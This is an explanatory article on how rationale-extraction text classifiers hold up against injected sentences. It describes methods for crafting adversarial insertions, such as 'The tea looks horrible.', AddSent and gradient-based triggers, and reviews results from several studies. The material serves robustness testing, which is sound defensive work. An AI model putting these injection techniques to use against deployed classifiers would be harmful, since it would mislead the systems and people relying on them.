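# Robustness of rationale-extraction models to adversarial or injected text

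## How a rationale-extraction model works and why it might ignore injected text

A rationale-extraction model is a text classifier that works in two steps. A selector picks out part of the input, called the rationale, and a predictor then assigns a label from that part alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) proposed the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* because it is hard to tell why a neural classifier gives a particular answer. Because the predictor receives only the rationale, a person who reads the rationale has read all the text used for the prediction. The selector is also called a "generator", "rationalizer" or "explainer", and Lei and colleagues call the predictor an "encoder".

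The same design might also offer some protection against injected text, which is text that someone other than the original author has added to a document, such as a product review or web page. If the selector leaves out the added text, the predictor never receives it. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this idea.

A reviewer writes that a beer "poured a very appealing copper reddish color" and was "very clear with an average head". The task is to label the review as positive or negative about the beer's appearance, and the correct label is positive. If someone adds the sentence "The tea looks horrible," the correct label is still positive, because the review is not about tea. A full-context model, an ordinary classifier that predicts from the whole input, may switch to negative because of the word "horrible". A rationale-extraction model could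 drop that word before its predictor runs.

The selector turns an input $x$ into a mask $z$, a list of $L$ zeros and ones, and the predictor receives the product $z \odot x$, in which every part with a zero is blank. In token-level selection, $L$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the mask can keep "very appealing copper reddish color" and drop the rest of the sentence. It can also split the injected sentence, keeping "tea" but dropping "horrible", the one word likely to do harm. In sentence-level selection, $L$ is the number of sentences, so the injected sentence is either kept or dropped as a whole. Sentence-level selection suits tasks where the evidence is a full statement, such as checking a claim against an encyclopedia passage.

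### Three ways to train the selector

Most datasets have labels but don't mark the words that justify them. The selector therefore has to learn from the predictor's success or failure which words to keep, under some pressure to keep the selection short. The three methods that recur in the robustness experiments apply that pressure differently.

Later papers call the method of Lei and colleagues RNP. It minimises an expected cost over masks that the selector draws at random from its own probabilities $p_\theta(z \mid x)$:

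$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\Big[\, \lVert f_\phi(z \odot x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t \lvert z_t - z_{t-1} \rvert \,\Big]$$

Here $f_\phi$ is the predictor and $y$ the correct rating, so the first term is the task loss. The $\lambda_1$ term penalizes each word kept, and the $\lambda_2$ term penalizes each switch between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. Keeping the five words "very appealing copper reddish color" in the middle of a review adds a penalty of $5\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$, while keeping five isolated words adds $5\lambda_1 + 10\lambda_2$. The average review in their beer data has about 145 words, which allows $2^{145}$ masks, far too many to sum over, so the training procedure samples a few masks and shifts probability away from those with high total loss. This worked well on ordinary reviews, where 96%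 of the words that the better version selected for appearance were in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance.

Sampling makes training unstable, however, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ give only loose control over how much the selector keeps. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, replaced the penalty on length with a target. Their method, VIB (variational information bottleneck), minimises

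$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\big[-\log q_\phi(y \mid z \odot x)\big] + \beta \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p_\theta(z_j \mid x) \,\big\|\, \mathrm{Bernoulli}(\pi)\,\big]$$

The task loss is now the negative logarithm of the probability $q_\phi$ that the predictor gives to the correct label. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) compares the selector's probability of keeping sentence $j$ with a preset rate $\pi$. With $\pi = 0.1$, a sentence that the selector would keep with probability 0.1 adds no penalty, while one that it would keep with probability 0.9 adds about 1.76 before multiplication by the weight $\beta$. Training therefore favours such a high probability only when the sentence reduces the task loss by more than the weighted penalty. During training, a smoothed version of the mask lets gradients pass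 through the selection step. At test time, the model ranks the sentences and keeps the top fraction $\pi$, so it selects the same share whatever the input contains. Even without an attack, VIB's task scores were between 0.5% and 10% below those of a full-context model.

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, removed the random draw altogether. Their selector gives each token a score $s_i$, and an optimisation step then finds the best mask within a budget $B$:

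$$\hat z = \arg\max_{z \in [0,1]^L,\ \sum_i z_i \le B} \Big( \sum_i s_i z_i + \sum_i r_{i,i+1}\, z_i z_{i+1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2 \Big)$$

The scores $r_{i,i+1}$, which are zero or positive, reward keeping neighbouring tokens together, and the squared term makes the solution suitable for gradient training. The model is trained only on the predictor's task loss for $\hat z \odot x$. The same input always yields the same mask in both training and testing, and the results varied less from run to run than those of most sampling methods. The entries of $\hat z$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, although Chen and colleagues print them as zeros and ones. Many are exactly zero, but a token with an entry of 0.2 still reaches the predictor in weakened form, which matters for filtering.

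### The filtering argument

Let $x'$ be the review $x$ with the tea sentence added. Suppose the mask for $x'$ is zero on every injected token and keeps exactly the same original text, with the same weights, as the mask for $x$. Suppose also that no other trace of the injection reaches the predictor. The predictor then receives the same input in both cases and, because it is a fixed function, returns the same prediction.

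The argument is attractive because it holds however the attacker words the sentence. But it is nearly true by definition, so the only doubt is whether a trained model meets its conditions, and each of them can fail.

The selector must process the injected text before it can exclude it. In RNP, the selector is a recurrent network that passes over the text in both directions. In VIB, it is a transformer that mixes information from the whole input before it scores any sentence. The two-stage design therefore moves the point of attack from the predictor to the selector. The training objectives also don't teach the selector to treat any sentence as suspect. They reward it for finding words that help predict the label, and in a corpus of beer reviews, "looks horrible" is strong evidence of an ugly beer. The selector would have to learn that the remark must be about the beer, and it probably learns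 little about that from reviews that never mention tea.

Even when the selector drops all the injected text, its choice among the original words can change, because each word's score depends on the surrounding text. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this shift with the same tea sentence in another beer review. The selector picks "tea", which the attacker added, along with "smell" and "grain", which were already in the review, and the prediction becomes wrong. If the selector has a quota, selecting an injected sentence can also push out a genuine one.

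The condition about traces is the easiest to overlook. A mask blanks out words but does not close the gap they leave. If the tea sentence comes first, the first word of the review moves from first place to fifth, or to sixth if the full stop counts as a token. Transformers encode position, so the predictor receives the same words with different position signals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that insertion changes the original text's position and the discourse structure, and that this may cause the predictor to make errors even when the selector has masked the inserted text.

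The gap left by a mask can also carry information. In pilot experiments for *RORA* (2024), a method for evaluating free-text explanations, models learned to exploit blanks. English puts negation on the auxiliary verb, so a blank before a main verb in an unexpected form probably hides a "not". Masking single words can therefore leak information about them, but a blank that replaces a complete sentence probably reveals little beyond the sentence's length and position.

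A more serious leak arises if the mask is applied too late in the network. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) points out that a word's contextual embedding, the vector that a transformer computes for it from its surroundings, may encode information from any other word in the input. If the whole attacked review goes through a transformer before the mask is applied, the vector kept for "color" may already contain information from "horrible". The attack can then influence the predictor even though the rationale leaves "horrible" out.

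Designers have several ways to prevent this. Zhang and colleagues define the mask as acting on word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word before any mixing with its neighbours. Paranjape and colleagues apply the same mask at every layer and attention head of the predictor, so that dropped sentences cannot influence the ones that remain. Jain and colleagues go further and train a separate classifier that receives only the extracted text. If that text arrives as a new, shorter document, the words also get new position numbers, and most of the shift disappears. Masking before encoding is still current practice. *TEFM* (2026), a method for structured data rather than free text, masks the raw input, keeps the top-scoring features after training and encodes the masked input afresh.

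Some inputs bypass the mask by design. When a task includes a question or a claim alongside the document, Paranjape and colleagues never mask the question, because they assume the predictor needs it. If an attacker can write into the question field, the mask won't filter that text.

These conditions are sufficient, but a model can violate them and still give the right label. Zhang and colleagues show an example where, after the words "yet coincidentally first as given" are added to a review, the prediction is still correct but the rationale is plainly wrong. An unchanged label is therefore weak evidence that the selector filtered anything out.

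### Models that highlight a rationale but read everything

Some models output a label and highlighted words, as the two-stage design does, but their classifier reads the full input, and the highlighting is a second output. If a review contains "The tea looks horrible.", the word "horrible" reaches the classifier whether or not the model highlights it.

Chen and colleagues use such a model for comparison. They take a full-context classifier built on BERT, a transformer encoder from 2018, and add a small layer that learns to mark the words or sentences that human annotators marked. Classification and marking share one encoder, but the marks don't change what the classifier reads.

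*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) presents a more recent joint design. In one pass, its transformer produces a label and, for every possible class, a mask with values between 0 and 1. The classifier trains on the unaltered text. To train the masks, the method feeds two altered copies of the text back into the same model, one that keeps the highlighted words and one that keeps the rest, and rewards masks for which the first copy yields the correct class and the second does not. The classifier never adapts to the altered copies. Brinner and Zarrieß chose this design because two-stage models often classify less accurately than ordinary ones, and because a selector that controls the predictor's input can determine the answer instead of explaining it. These are good reasons when explanation is the goal, but the design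 does not filter any text out before classification.

Two years earlier, *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2023) presented a method that requires no special training of the classifier. For each input, it searches for a mask that preserves the evidence for a class while replacing as much of the remaining text as possible with padding. Because the mask is computed after the classifier has made its prediction, it cannot have protected that prediction from injected text.

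Anyone evaluating an unfamiliar model can test whether the words its mask drops still reach the predictor by holding the mask fixed, rewriting those words, and running the predictor again. If the output changes, the dropped text is reaching the predictor by some route.

### Two faults that training can leave behind

A model can have a true two-stage architecture and still filter badly because of what its selector and predictor have learned. One of the two known faults is degeneration, in which the selector picks meaningless tokens, such as punctuation marks, and the predictor learns to infer the label from them. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a minimal example in which the selector keeps only the first word of a text when the label is negative and only the last word when it is positive. The predictor can then score perfectly by detecting which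 end the word came from, even though the one-word rationale explains nothing about the label.

They also found something close to this in practice. One beer review calls the drink "really cloudy" and says it "looks pretty gross", with no head and no lacing. A selector that had access to a first guess at the label kept a full stop, "looks", and two instances of "no". Zhang and colleagues trace degeneration to early training, when the predictor overfits to noise from the untrained selector and the selector then adapts to that predictor. Guerreiro and Martins use "degeneration" for a different failure, in which the selector keeps the whole text or none of it.

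Degeneration defeats the filtering argument, and inspecting the dropped words would not reveal it. Suppose the model uses the first-word, last-word code and the tea sentence is inserted in the middle of the positive review. Because of the word "horrible", the selector classifies the review as negative and keeps the first word instead of the last. The prediction flips even though no injected word reaches the predictor. To discourage degeneration, Yu and colleagues add a third network, the complement predictor, which is trained to predict the label from the words outside the rationale, while the selector is trained to make it fail. If the selector encodes the label in punctuation marks, all the real evidence stays outside the rationale, so the complement predictor succeeds and the selector is penalised. This discourages empty codes, but it offers no direct defence against injected text that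 resembles real evidence.

Spurious correlation is the more familiar fault. The selector keeps meaningful text that helps predict the label in the training data but only accompanies the real reason for it. The beer reviews rate appearance, smell, palate and taste, and Lei and colleagues report an average correlation of 63.5% between the ratings. Beers that look good tend to smell good, so training a selector on appearance ratings rewards it for keeping words about aroma. An injected complaint about a smell could therefore be enough to change the predicted appearance rating, even if it doesn't mention how anything looks.

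## Building an attacked test set and scoring the model on it

To check a trained model for these faults, a tester adds text to each of a set of ordinary inputs with known answers and compares the model's behaviour before and after. The results depend heavily on what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows about the model, what text the attacker adds, and where.

### What the attacker may change

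An attacker could add, edit or delete text, but only adding text tests the selector on its own. If the attacker adds the tea sentence to a review that calls a beer's colour "very appealing", a mask can undo the attack by dropping that sentence. If the attacker instead changes "appealing" to "appalling", no mask can restore the original word, so a wrong prediction is weak evidence of how well the selector filters. The correct label may also have changed, since a reviewer who finds the colour appalling doesn't like how the beer looks.

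Chen and colleagues limit their attacks to added text because, even if a selector finds the edited words in a rewritten passage, the predictor may be too weak to reason about the new meaning. Added text also makes scoring easier, since the tester knows exactly which tokens the selector should drop, whereas after an edit the selector may be right to keep the changed words.

They add whole sentences, which leaves the existing sentences intact and means the same attack can be used on both token-level and sentence-level selectors. They attack only at test time, so the model never trains on attacked inputs. An attacker who could write into the training data would pose a different problem, because the selector might learn to keep the attacker's words.

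### What the attacker knows about the model

Jia and Liang (2017) introduced the practice of testing language models with added sentences in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They used SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a span of the paragraph. Adding one sentence to the paragraph cut the average F1 score of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4, where F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer.

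The attacks need different amounts of access to the model. AddOneSent needs none, because it adds a sentence chosen at random from a set of human-approved sentences. AddSent runs the model on every approved sentence for a question, up to five, and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. AddAny builds a string of ten words, replacing one word at a time with whichever candidate most lowers the model's expected score. It needs the model's probabilities as well as its answers, and can take thousands of queries per example.

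Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker with far more knowledge, who has access to the model's structure, gradients, word embeddings and selection budget (the share of the input the selector may keep). They use this access to search for triggers, which are short token sequences that disturb the model when inserted into many different inputs.

More access to a model makes an attack stronger but also more specific to that model. The strings that AddAny found for BiDAF, a recurrent question-answering model from 2016, cut that model's F1 to 4.8, while three other models scored between 46.4 and 60.5 on the same strings. A test set built against one model therefore makes the others look safer than they are. Comparing models requires text that doesn't depend on any of them, which is why Chen and colleagues chose model-independent attacks. They concede that strong gradient-based attacks would probably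 break every model they tested. A tester who needs to know whether a determined attacker could get past a particular filter should search for attacks against that filter.

### What text to add

Chen and colleagues define three AddText attacks. AddText-Rand adds random tokens from the task's vocabulary, which a person can easily spot and ignore. AddText-Wiki adds a fluent but almost certainly irrelevant sentence chosen at random from English Wikipedia, such as one about Sonic the Hedgehog. AddText-Adv adds a crafted sentence that shares words with the input but leaves the correct answer unchanged.

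Random words and Wikipedia sentences lower the models' scores by only about one or two points, so they are most useful as controls. If random words lower a model's score by much more than that, the model is probably reacting to the extra length or the shifted positions. The crafted sentence is the main test, but before drawing any conclusion about filtering, a tester should confirm that the same attacked inputs also lower the accuracy of an ordinary full-context classifier.

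The crafted sentence is based on AddSent, which Jia and Liang illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" The procedure first changes the question's meaning by replacing "domestic" with its antonym "foreign" and "ABC" with "NBC", a name with a similar word vector. It then takes a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, here "Central Park", from a prepared list. A set of about 50 hand-written rules combines the altered question and the fake answer into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, crowdworkers correct the grammar and discard unsuitable sentences.

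The result resembles an answer to the question without being one. It exposes a weakness that Jia and Liang call overstability, where the model fails to react when a change of wording changes the meaning. Attacks on image classifiers usually exploit the opposite weakness, a strong reaction to changes too small to matter.

Chen and colleagues adapt the method to five datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Starting point | Injected sentence |
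|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Decide whether a passage supports or refutes a claim | "Jennifer Lopez was married." | "Jason Bourne was unmarried." |
| MultiRC | Decide whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right | "What did Jenny and her friends enjoy when they walked to the sand?", with the answer "The sun" | "Jesse and her foe enjoy the moon when they walked to the sand." |
| SQuAD | Find the answer to a question in a passage | "Where did Super Bowl 50 take place?" | "The Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago." |
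| Beer | Label a review's view of the beer's appearance | Positive label | "The tea looks horrible." |
| Hotel | Label a review's view of the hotel's cleanliness | Positive label | "My car is very filthy." |

For FEVER, they replace nouns and adjectives in the claim with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The example in the table also replaces the name, which has no antonym, so they probably adopted Jia and Liang's treatment of names too. Changing the name keeps the label correct, because "Jennifer Lopez was unmarried" would contradict the passage, while a statement about Jason Bourne is not evidence about Lopez. For MultiRC, they transform the question and the proposed answer separately by the same procedure, and for SQuAD they reuse the AddOneSent sentences. In all three tasks, they add the new sentence to the passage and leave the original claim or question unchanged.

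Reviews have no accompanying question, so the Beer and Hotel attacks use the template "{SUBJECT} is {ADJ}", with an adjective that contradicts the review's label. For example, an attack might add "The tea looks fabulous." to a negative beer review. Building the test set therefore requires knowing each review's correct label.

The written description of these two attacks appears to swap their nouns. It assigns "car" to Beer and a range of nouns from "tea" to "carpet" to Hotel, but the printed examples put tea in beer reviews and a car in a hotel review. The examples are more plausible, because a disgusting carpet in a hotel review would be evidence about cleanliness, and adding it could change the correct label.

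Templates also yield very little variety. The car template has one noun and eight adjectives, so it makes only eight basic sentences, however many reviews they go into. A score on such a set measures the model's response to those eight sentences, and a different adjective could produce a very different score. It is worth including both adjectives close to the task, such as "filthy" for cleanliness, and more distant ones, such as "old", and scoring the two groups separately.

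### Where to put it

Jia and Liang always add their sentence at the end of the paragraph. They avoid the beginning because readers expect a paragraph to open with its topic, and the middle because an insertion there can separate a pronoun from the person it refers to. This happens in an attacked MultiRC story printed by Chen and colleagues. After Jenny and her friends fall asleep on the beach, the injected sentence introduces Jesse and her foe, and the next original sentence begins "They woke up". "They" now seems to refer to Jesse and her foe. This doesn't change the answer about enjoying the sun, but it could change an answer about who woke up.

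Chen and colleagues place the attack sentence at the beginning and at the end and report the average, with a separate analysis of random positions. The average can hide a large difference. On SQuAD, their VIB model loses 36.2 points when the sentence comes first and 5.0 when it comes last, but the main results show the average drop of 20.6. A real attacker would choose the more damaging position, so a tester should report each one separately.

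Zhang and colleagues let their attacker insert five tokens in each of five places: before the first sentence, at three other sentence boundaries, and at the end. This adds 25 tokens to an input of at most 256. They insert only between sentences to avoid changing the meaning of any single sentence. Their attacker therefore has more room to insert text than the one in the AddText tests, and it also has access to gradients.

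Many models truncate inputs that exceed a maximum length, which can spoil a test without any visible sign. If the injected sentence is at the end of a long document, truncation may remove it, and the model will seem to have resisted an attack it never received. If the sentence is at the start, it can push genuine evidence past the limit and cause an error unrelated to how the model selects rationales. The tester should check that both the injected text and the evidence remain after truncation.

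A second attacked set, with different wording and the injected text in a different position, is useful if the model's developers have seen the first. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on automatically generated attack sentences, and its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the list of fake answers and moved the attack sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning. The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, barely better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

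### Checking that the correct answer has not changed

An attacked example is valid only if a person would still give the original answer. Testers who don't check this may count a correct answer based on new evidence as an error.

Jia and Liang had three crowdworkers review each candidate sentence and remove any that was ungrammatical or contradicted the correct answer. In a separate evaluation, they had groups of three answer the questions from original and attacked paragraphs, and scored the majority answer. Human F1 was 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 on those attacked with AddOneSent.

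The human score fell to 79.5 under AddSent, but much of that fall comes from scoring each question by the worst result over up to five sentences. This gives people up to five chances to make an ordinary mistake. If each group errs on 5% of questions, independently of the others, at least one of five groups will err on about 23% of them. A human check should therefore use one fixed sentence per example.

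When people answered correctly at first but wrongly under attack, they took the wrong answer from the injected sentence in 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the models. Jia and Liang also read 100 of one model's failures and found only one injected sentence that could count as a real answer to the question, because the procedure had replaced "Muslim" with the related word "Islamic". They found no such case in 100 failures under AddAny, whose strings are gibberish.

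For a new test set, human readers should do the task on the attacked text with the injected sentence unmarked, and the tester should discard examples where the majority answer changes. Checking a sample is probably enough for the review templates, because they use so few sentences, but automatic antonym replacement produces a new sentence for every example, and each can have a different error.

### Scoring the prediction

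Chen and colleagues measure prediction robustness, the model's ability to keep its prediction under attack, by the drop in task score:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[f\big(M(x),y\big)-f\big(M(A(x)),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the test set, $M$ the model and $A(x)$ the attacked version of input $x$. For classification, $f$ is 1 if the prediction matches the correct label $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. For SQuAD, $f$ is the F1 score of the answer.

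Improvements and losses cancel out in the average drop in accuracy. If an attack turns 10 correct predictions in 100 into errors and 4 errors into correct predictions, accuracy drops by 6 points, although 14 predictions have changed. Zhang and colleagues take the absolute value of each difference before averaging, which gives 14. With two labels, their score is the share of predictions that flip, and they treat a score within 5% as broadly unchanged.

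A small drop can also mean that the model scored only slightly better than a baseline that always chooses the more common label. If that baseline scores 55%, a model that scores 60% before the attack can fall only five points before it is no better than the baseline. The drop should therefore appear next to the model's original score and the baseline score.

### Scoring the rationale

To show whether the selector excluded the injected text, Chen and colleagues add two scores. Let $R$ be the set of tokens or sentences that the selector keeps, $G$ the gold rationale (the part that human annotators marked as the evidence), and $I$ the injected text. For one example,

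$$\mathrm{GR}=\frac{2\,|R\cap G|}{|R|+|G|},\qquad \mathrm{AR}=\frac{|R\cap I|}{|I|}$$

and both are then averaged over the test set. GR, the gold rationale F1, combines precision (how much of the kept text is gold) with recall (how much of the gold text the selector keeps). AR, the attack capture rate, is the share of the injected text that ends up in the rationale, so zero is best.

For example, suppose a passage has nine original sentences and one injected sentence, and sentences 2 and 5 are gold. The selector keeps four sentences: 2, 7, 8 and the injected one. Precision is 1/4 and recall is 1/2, so GR is $2\times1/(4+2)$, or 0.33. AR is 1 because the selector kept the only injected sentence.

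Some papers measure overlap with the gold rationale by intersection over union, $|R\cap G|/|R\cup G|$. In the example, the two sets share one sentence and together contain five, so the same selection scores 0.20. Zhang and colleagues call their score "Gold Rationale F1", but the formula they print is intersection over union, so their values can't safely be compared with those of Chen and colleagues. For a single example, an intersection over union of $J$ converts to an F1 of $2J/(1+J)$, but the conversion doesn't hold for averages over a dataset.

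The selection budget can cap GR, and it determines the AR expected by chance. If a selector has to keep four of ten sentences and only two are gold, its GR can't exceed 0.67, and random selection would capture the injected sentence 40% of the time. Chen and colleagues set the budget at 70% for SQuAD, 40% for FEVER, 20% for MultiRC, 15% for Hotel and 10% for Beer. An AR of 0.5 would therefore be lower, and so better, than chance on SQuAD, but five times the chance rate on Beer.

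The budget also casts doubt on one of their own figures. They report a GR of 86.2 (out of 100) for VIB on SQuAD, with the sentence containing the answer as the gold rationale. But a selector that keeps three sentences, one of them gold, scores only 50. The reported figure probably measures how often the selector kept the gold sentence, whatever else it kept.

Token-level AR has a different weakness, which is that it counts every attack token equally. "The tea looks horrible." has five tokens, counting the full stop. A selector that keeps only "horrible" has an AR of 0.2 but passes the decisive word to the predictor. A selector that keeps the other four tokens has an AR of 0.8 but passes on almost nothing harmful. For template attacks, the tester should also record how often the selector keeps the adjective, as Chen and colleagues do in one of their analyses.

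The tester should match tokens by position when counting, since a review may contain its own "looks", which should not add to the count if the selector keeps it. For a model such as SPECTRA, whose mask can contain fractions, any value above zero should count as kept.

### Comparing the rationale before and after the attack

Explanation robustness means that the selector keeps choosing the same text when someone adds to the input. GR and AR after the attack can't establish this, because the same final selection can follow from quite different starting points. Zhang and colleagues therefore add two shift scores. If $R_0$ is the rationale for the original input,

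$$\mathrm{shift}=\frac{|R\cap R_0|}{|R_0|},\qquad \mathrm{shift}_G=\frac{|R\cap R_0\cap G|}{|R_0\cap G|}$$

The first score is the share of the original rationale that the selector still keeps, and the second is the same share for the gold part alone. Zhang and colleagues call both F1 scores, but the printed formulas compute recall. They don't count the new text that the selector selects, so a selector that responded to an attack by keeping the whole document would score a perfect 1.

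Suppose the budget in the example is 40% of the sentences, rounded down. The selector then keeps three of the nine sentences in the original text and four of the ten in the attacked text. The table compares two possible before-and-after cases, both of which end with the selector keeping sentences 2, 7, 8 and the injected one.

| Score | Kept 2, 5 and 7 before the attack | Kept 2, 7 and 8 before the attack |
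|---|---|---|
| GR before | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| GR after | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| AR | 1 | 1 |
| Shift | 0.67 | 1 |
| Shift within the gold rationale | 0.50 | 1 |

In the first case, the attack has displaced a gold sentence. In the second, the selector has kept all its earlier choices and used its one extra place for the injected sentence, so GR falls from 0.40 to 0.33 only because the rationale is longer. Zhang and colleagues track this growth with another score, the share of the input selected before the attack minus the share selected after it.

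They average all their rationale scores over only the examples whose prediction stays the same, because a flipped prediction tends to come with a larger change in the rationale. This suits their study of attacks that damage the explanation without changing the prediction. For judging a filter, however, the average leaves out the cases where the attack did the most harm. It also scores models with different flip rates on different sets of examples. Reporting the scores for all examples as well avoids both problems.

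Chen and colleagues connect selection with prediction by sorting attacked examples into four groups, based on whether the selector kept the gold rationale and whether it kept the injected sentence, and computing accuracy within each. If accuracy is poor even when the selector kept the gold rationale and dropped the injected sentence, the selector's choices cannot fully explain the errors.

### How far to trust the gold rationale

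GR treats the annotators' marking as correct, but people can disagree about what counts as evidence. *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) examined this in law, using ten cases from the European Court of Human Rights, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. One legal expert marked the facts that supported a violation. A second expert read only the marked text and judged whether it supported that conclusion and was sufficient to reach it. The second expert also judged rationales extracted automatically by MaRC, the mask search by Brinner and Zarrieß, and by ISR, which chooses among several token-scoring methods for each document.

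MaRC's rationales failed both tests in seven of ten cases, and ISR's failed both in nine of ten. Many were fragments, such as "stated that, based". The human expert chose whole paragraphs or long unbroken stretches, marking 91 passages, compared with 168 for MaRC and 108 for ISR. MaRC had still done well on the automatic measures of how much the classifier's prediction depended on the selected text. Both methods explain a classifier that has read the whole document, so these failures don't apply directly to models that select text before classifying.

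The experts' difficulty in agreeing matters more for GR. Four of them needed twelve pilot decisions to settle their guidelines. Then, on five cases, they judged separately whether each automatically selected passage supported the outcome. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for MaRC's passages and 0.53 for ISR's. Namazov and colleagues eventually dropped these passage-by-passage judgements because single passages gave so little information about the outcome. Only one expert marked the human rationales, so the study doesn't measure how far two experts' markings would overlap. That expert's marking is probably incomplete, given that the experts disagreed even over passages that had already been selected.

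The experts tend to mark whole paragraphs, which can also lower the GR of token-level models. If the gold rationale is a 60-word paragraph and the selector keeps only the ten words that decide the case, precision is perfect but GR is 0.29. A low GR may therefore reflect a difference in how much text people and models mark.

Language models could not replace the expert here. Three open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 reached an agreement of at most 0.29 with the second expert on sufficiency, where 0 is again chance, and their judgments of the same document often conflicted. Stronger models may do better, but a tester would first have to check their judgments against people's.

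The change in GR on the same examples is safer to interpret than its level, because a questionable marking affects the scores both before and after the attack. AR and the first shift score avoid this problem because they require only a record of which text the tester added and which text the selector kept. They therefore also work on unannotated datasets.

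## Comparing a rationale model with one that reads everything

In July 2022, Chen and colleagues published the main test of whether a selector protects a classifier from injected text. They compared VIB and SPECTRA, both trained without gold rationales, with a full-context model on the five datasets described above. The full-context model has one BERT encoder, while each rationale model has two, one for the selector and one for the predictor, and therefore about twice as many parameters. For each model, they kept the version that scored best on ordinary development data, without considering its resistance to attack.

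The table covers only the crafted-sentence attack, since the other two attacks did little damage to any model. Each cell gives the score before and after the attack, with the drop in brackets. The scores after the attack are averaged over the start and end positions. Scores are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other datasets, and the last column gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common label.

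| Dataset | Full-context model | VIB | SPECTRA | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 (12.8) | 87.8 → 82.6 (5.2) | 84.0 → 76.5 (7.6) | 50.7 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 (7.7) | 65.4 → 63.6 (1.8) | 63.8 → 63.3 (0.5) | 54.8 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 (28.1) | 77.1 → 56.5 (20.6) | 65.5 → 45.5 (20.0) | – |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 (34.3) | 93.8 → 88.0 (5.8) | 95.4 → 89.7 (5.7) | 68.9 |
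| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 (20.2) | 94.0 → 59.3 (34.8) | 94.5 → 51.3 (43.2) | 50.0 |

Some drops differ by 0.1 from the difference between the two scores because of rounding. SPECTRA's drop on Hotel is 46 points in the paper's text but 43.2 in its results table.

### How far each model falls

Chen and colleagues emphasise the size of the drop, which is smaller for both rationale models than for the full-context model on four of the five datasets. The difference is largest on Beer, where SPECTRA loses 5.7 points and the full-context model loses 34.3. The full-context model's score there falls to 59.5, below the 68.9 it would get by giving every review the same label.

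VIB also beat the full-context model on Beer when Chen and colleagues added "The carpet looks really ugly" or its positive counterpart instead of the sentence about tea. VIB scored 83.1 and the full-context model 61.6. VIB's lead was still large at 21.5 points, down from 28.5 with the tea sentence.

Hotel is the exception, where both rationale models lose more performance than the full-context model and SPECTRA falls to about chance. This happens because the selectors often keep words such as "filthy" from the injected sentence.

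The rationale models' small drops on MultiRC are less impressive when compared with the baseline in the last column. Before the attack, the full-context model scores 15.9 points above the baseline and SPECTRA only 9.0. After the attack, they score 8.2 and 8.5 points above it. SPECTRA loses only half a point, but the full-context model starts higher and ends at about the same score. On SQuAD, the full-context model loses 28.1 points and SPECTRA 20.0, but these losses are similar as a share of their original scores, at 32% and 31%.

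### What each model scores under attack

Someone choosing a model needs to know how often it will be right, so the scores themselves matter more than the drops. The case for rationale models is weaker on these scores. Under attack, VIB leads the full-context model by 4.7 points on FEVER and 28.5 on Beer, but trails it by 2.6 on SQuAD and 20.0 on Hotel. The two are about level on MultiRC, at 63.6 and 63.0.

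SPECTRA clearly outperforms the full-context model only on Beer. On FEVER, its score drops less but still ends up 1.4 points lower, and on SQuAD it ends up 13.6 points lower.

The smaller differences may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues give one score per model and dataset, with no range across repeated training runs. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies for BERT-based models on beer reviews with spreads of about 2 to 4 points. If the variation in the 2022 experiment was similar, the 0.6-point gap on MultiRC is not evidence of a real difference, and the order on SQuAD is uncertain. VIB's lead on FEVER is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The gaps on Beer and Hotel are too large to be explained by this variation.

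### The cost on clean text

A rationale model can lose fewer points under attack than a full-context model and still score lower, because it often scores lower before the attack. On unattacked text, VIB trails the full-context model by 2.9 points on FEVER, 5.3 on MultiRC, 5.5 on Hotel and 10.1 on SQuAD. SPECTRA trails it by 21.7 points on SQuAD. On Beer, however, VIB ties with the full-context model and SPECTRA beats it by 1.6 points.

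The reason VIB scores lower than the full-context model is clearest on SQuAD. The predictor has to copy its answer out of the passage, so it can rarely answer correctly if the selector drops the sentence containing the answer. Judging by its gold rationale score, VIB kept that sentence for about 86% of questions. If the predictor matched the full-context model on those questions and scored nothing on the rest, its F1 would be 0.862 × 87.2, or 75.2, which is close to VIB's actual score of 77.1. Dropped answer sentences could therefore account for nearly the whole gap. This explanation also fits the results for a version of VIB trained on gold rationales, which kept the answer sentence almost every time and scored 86.5 on clean text.

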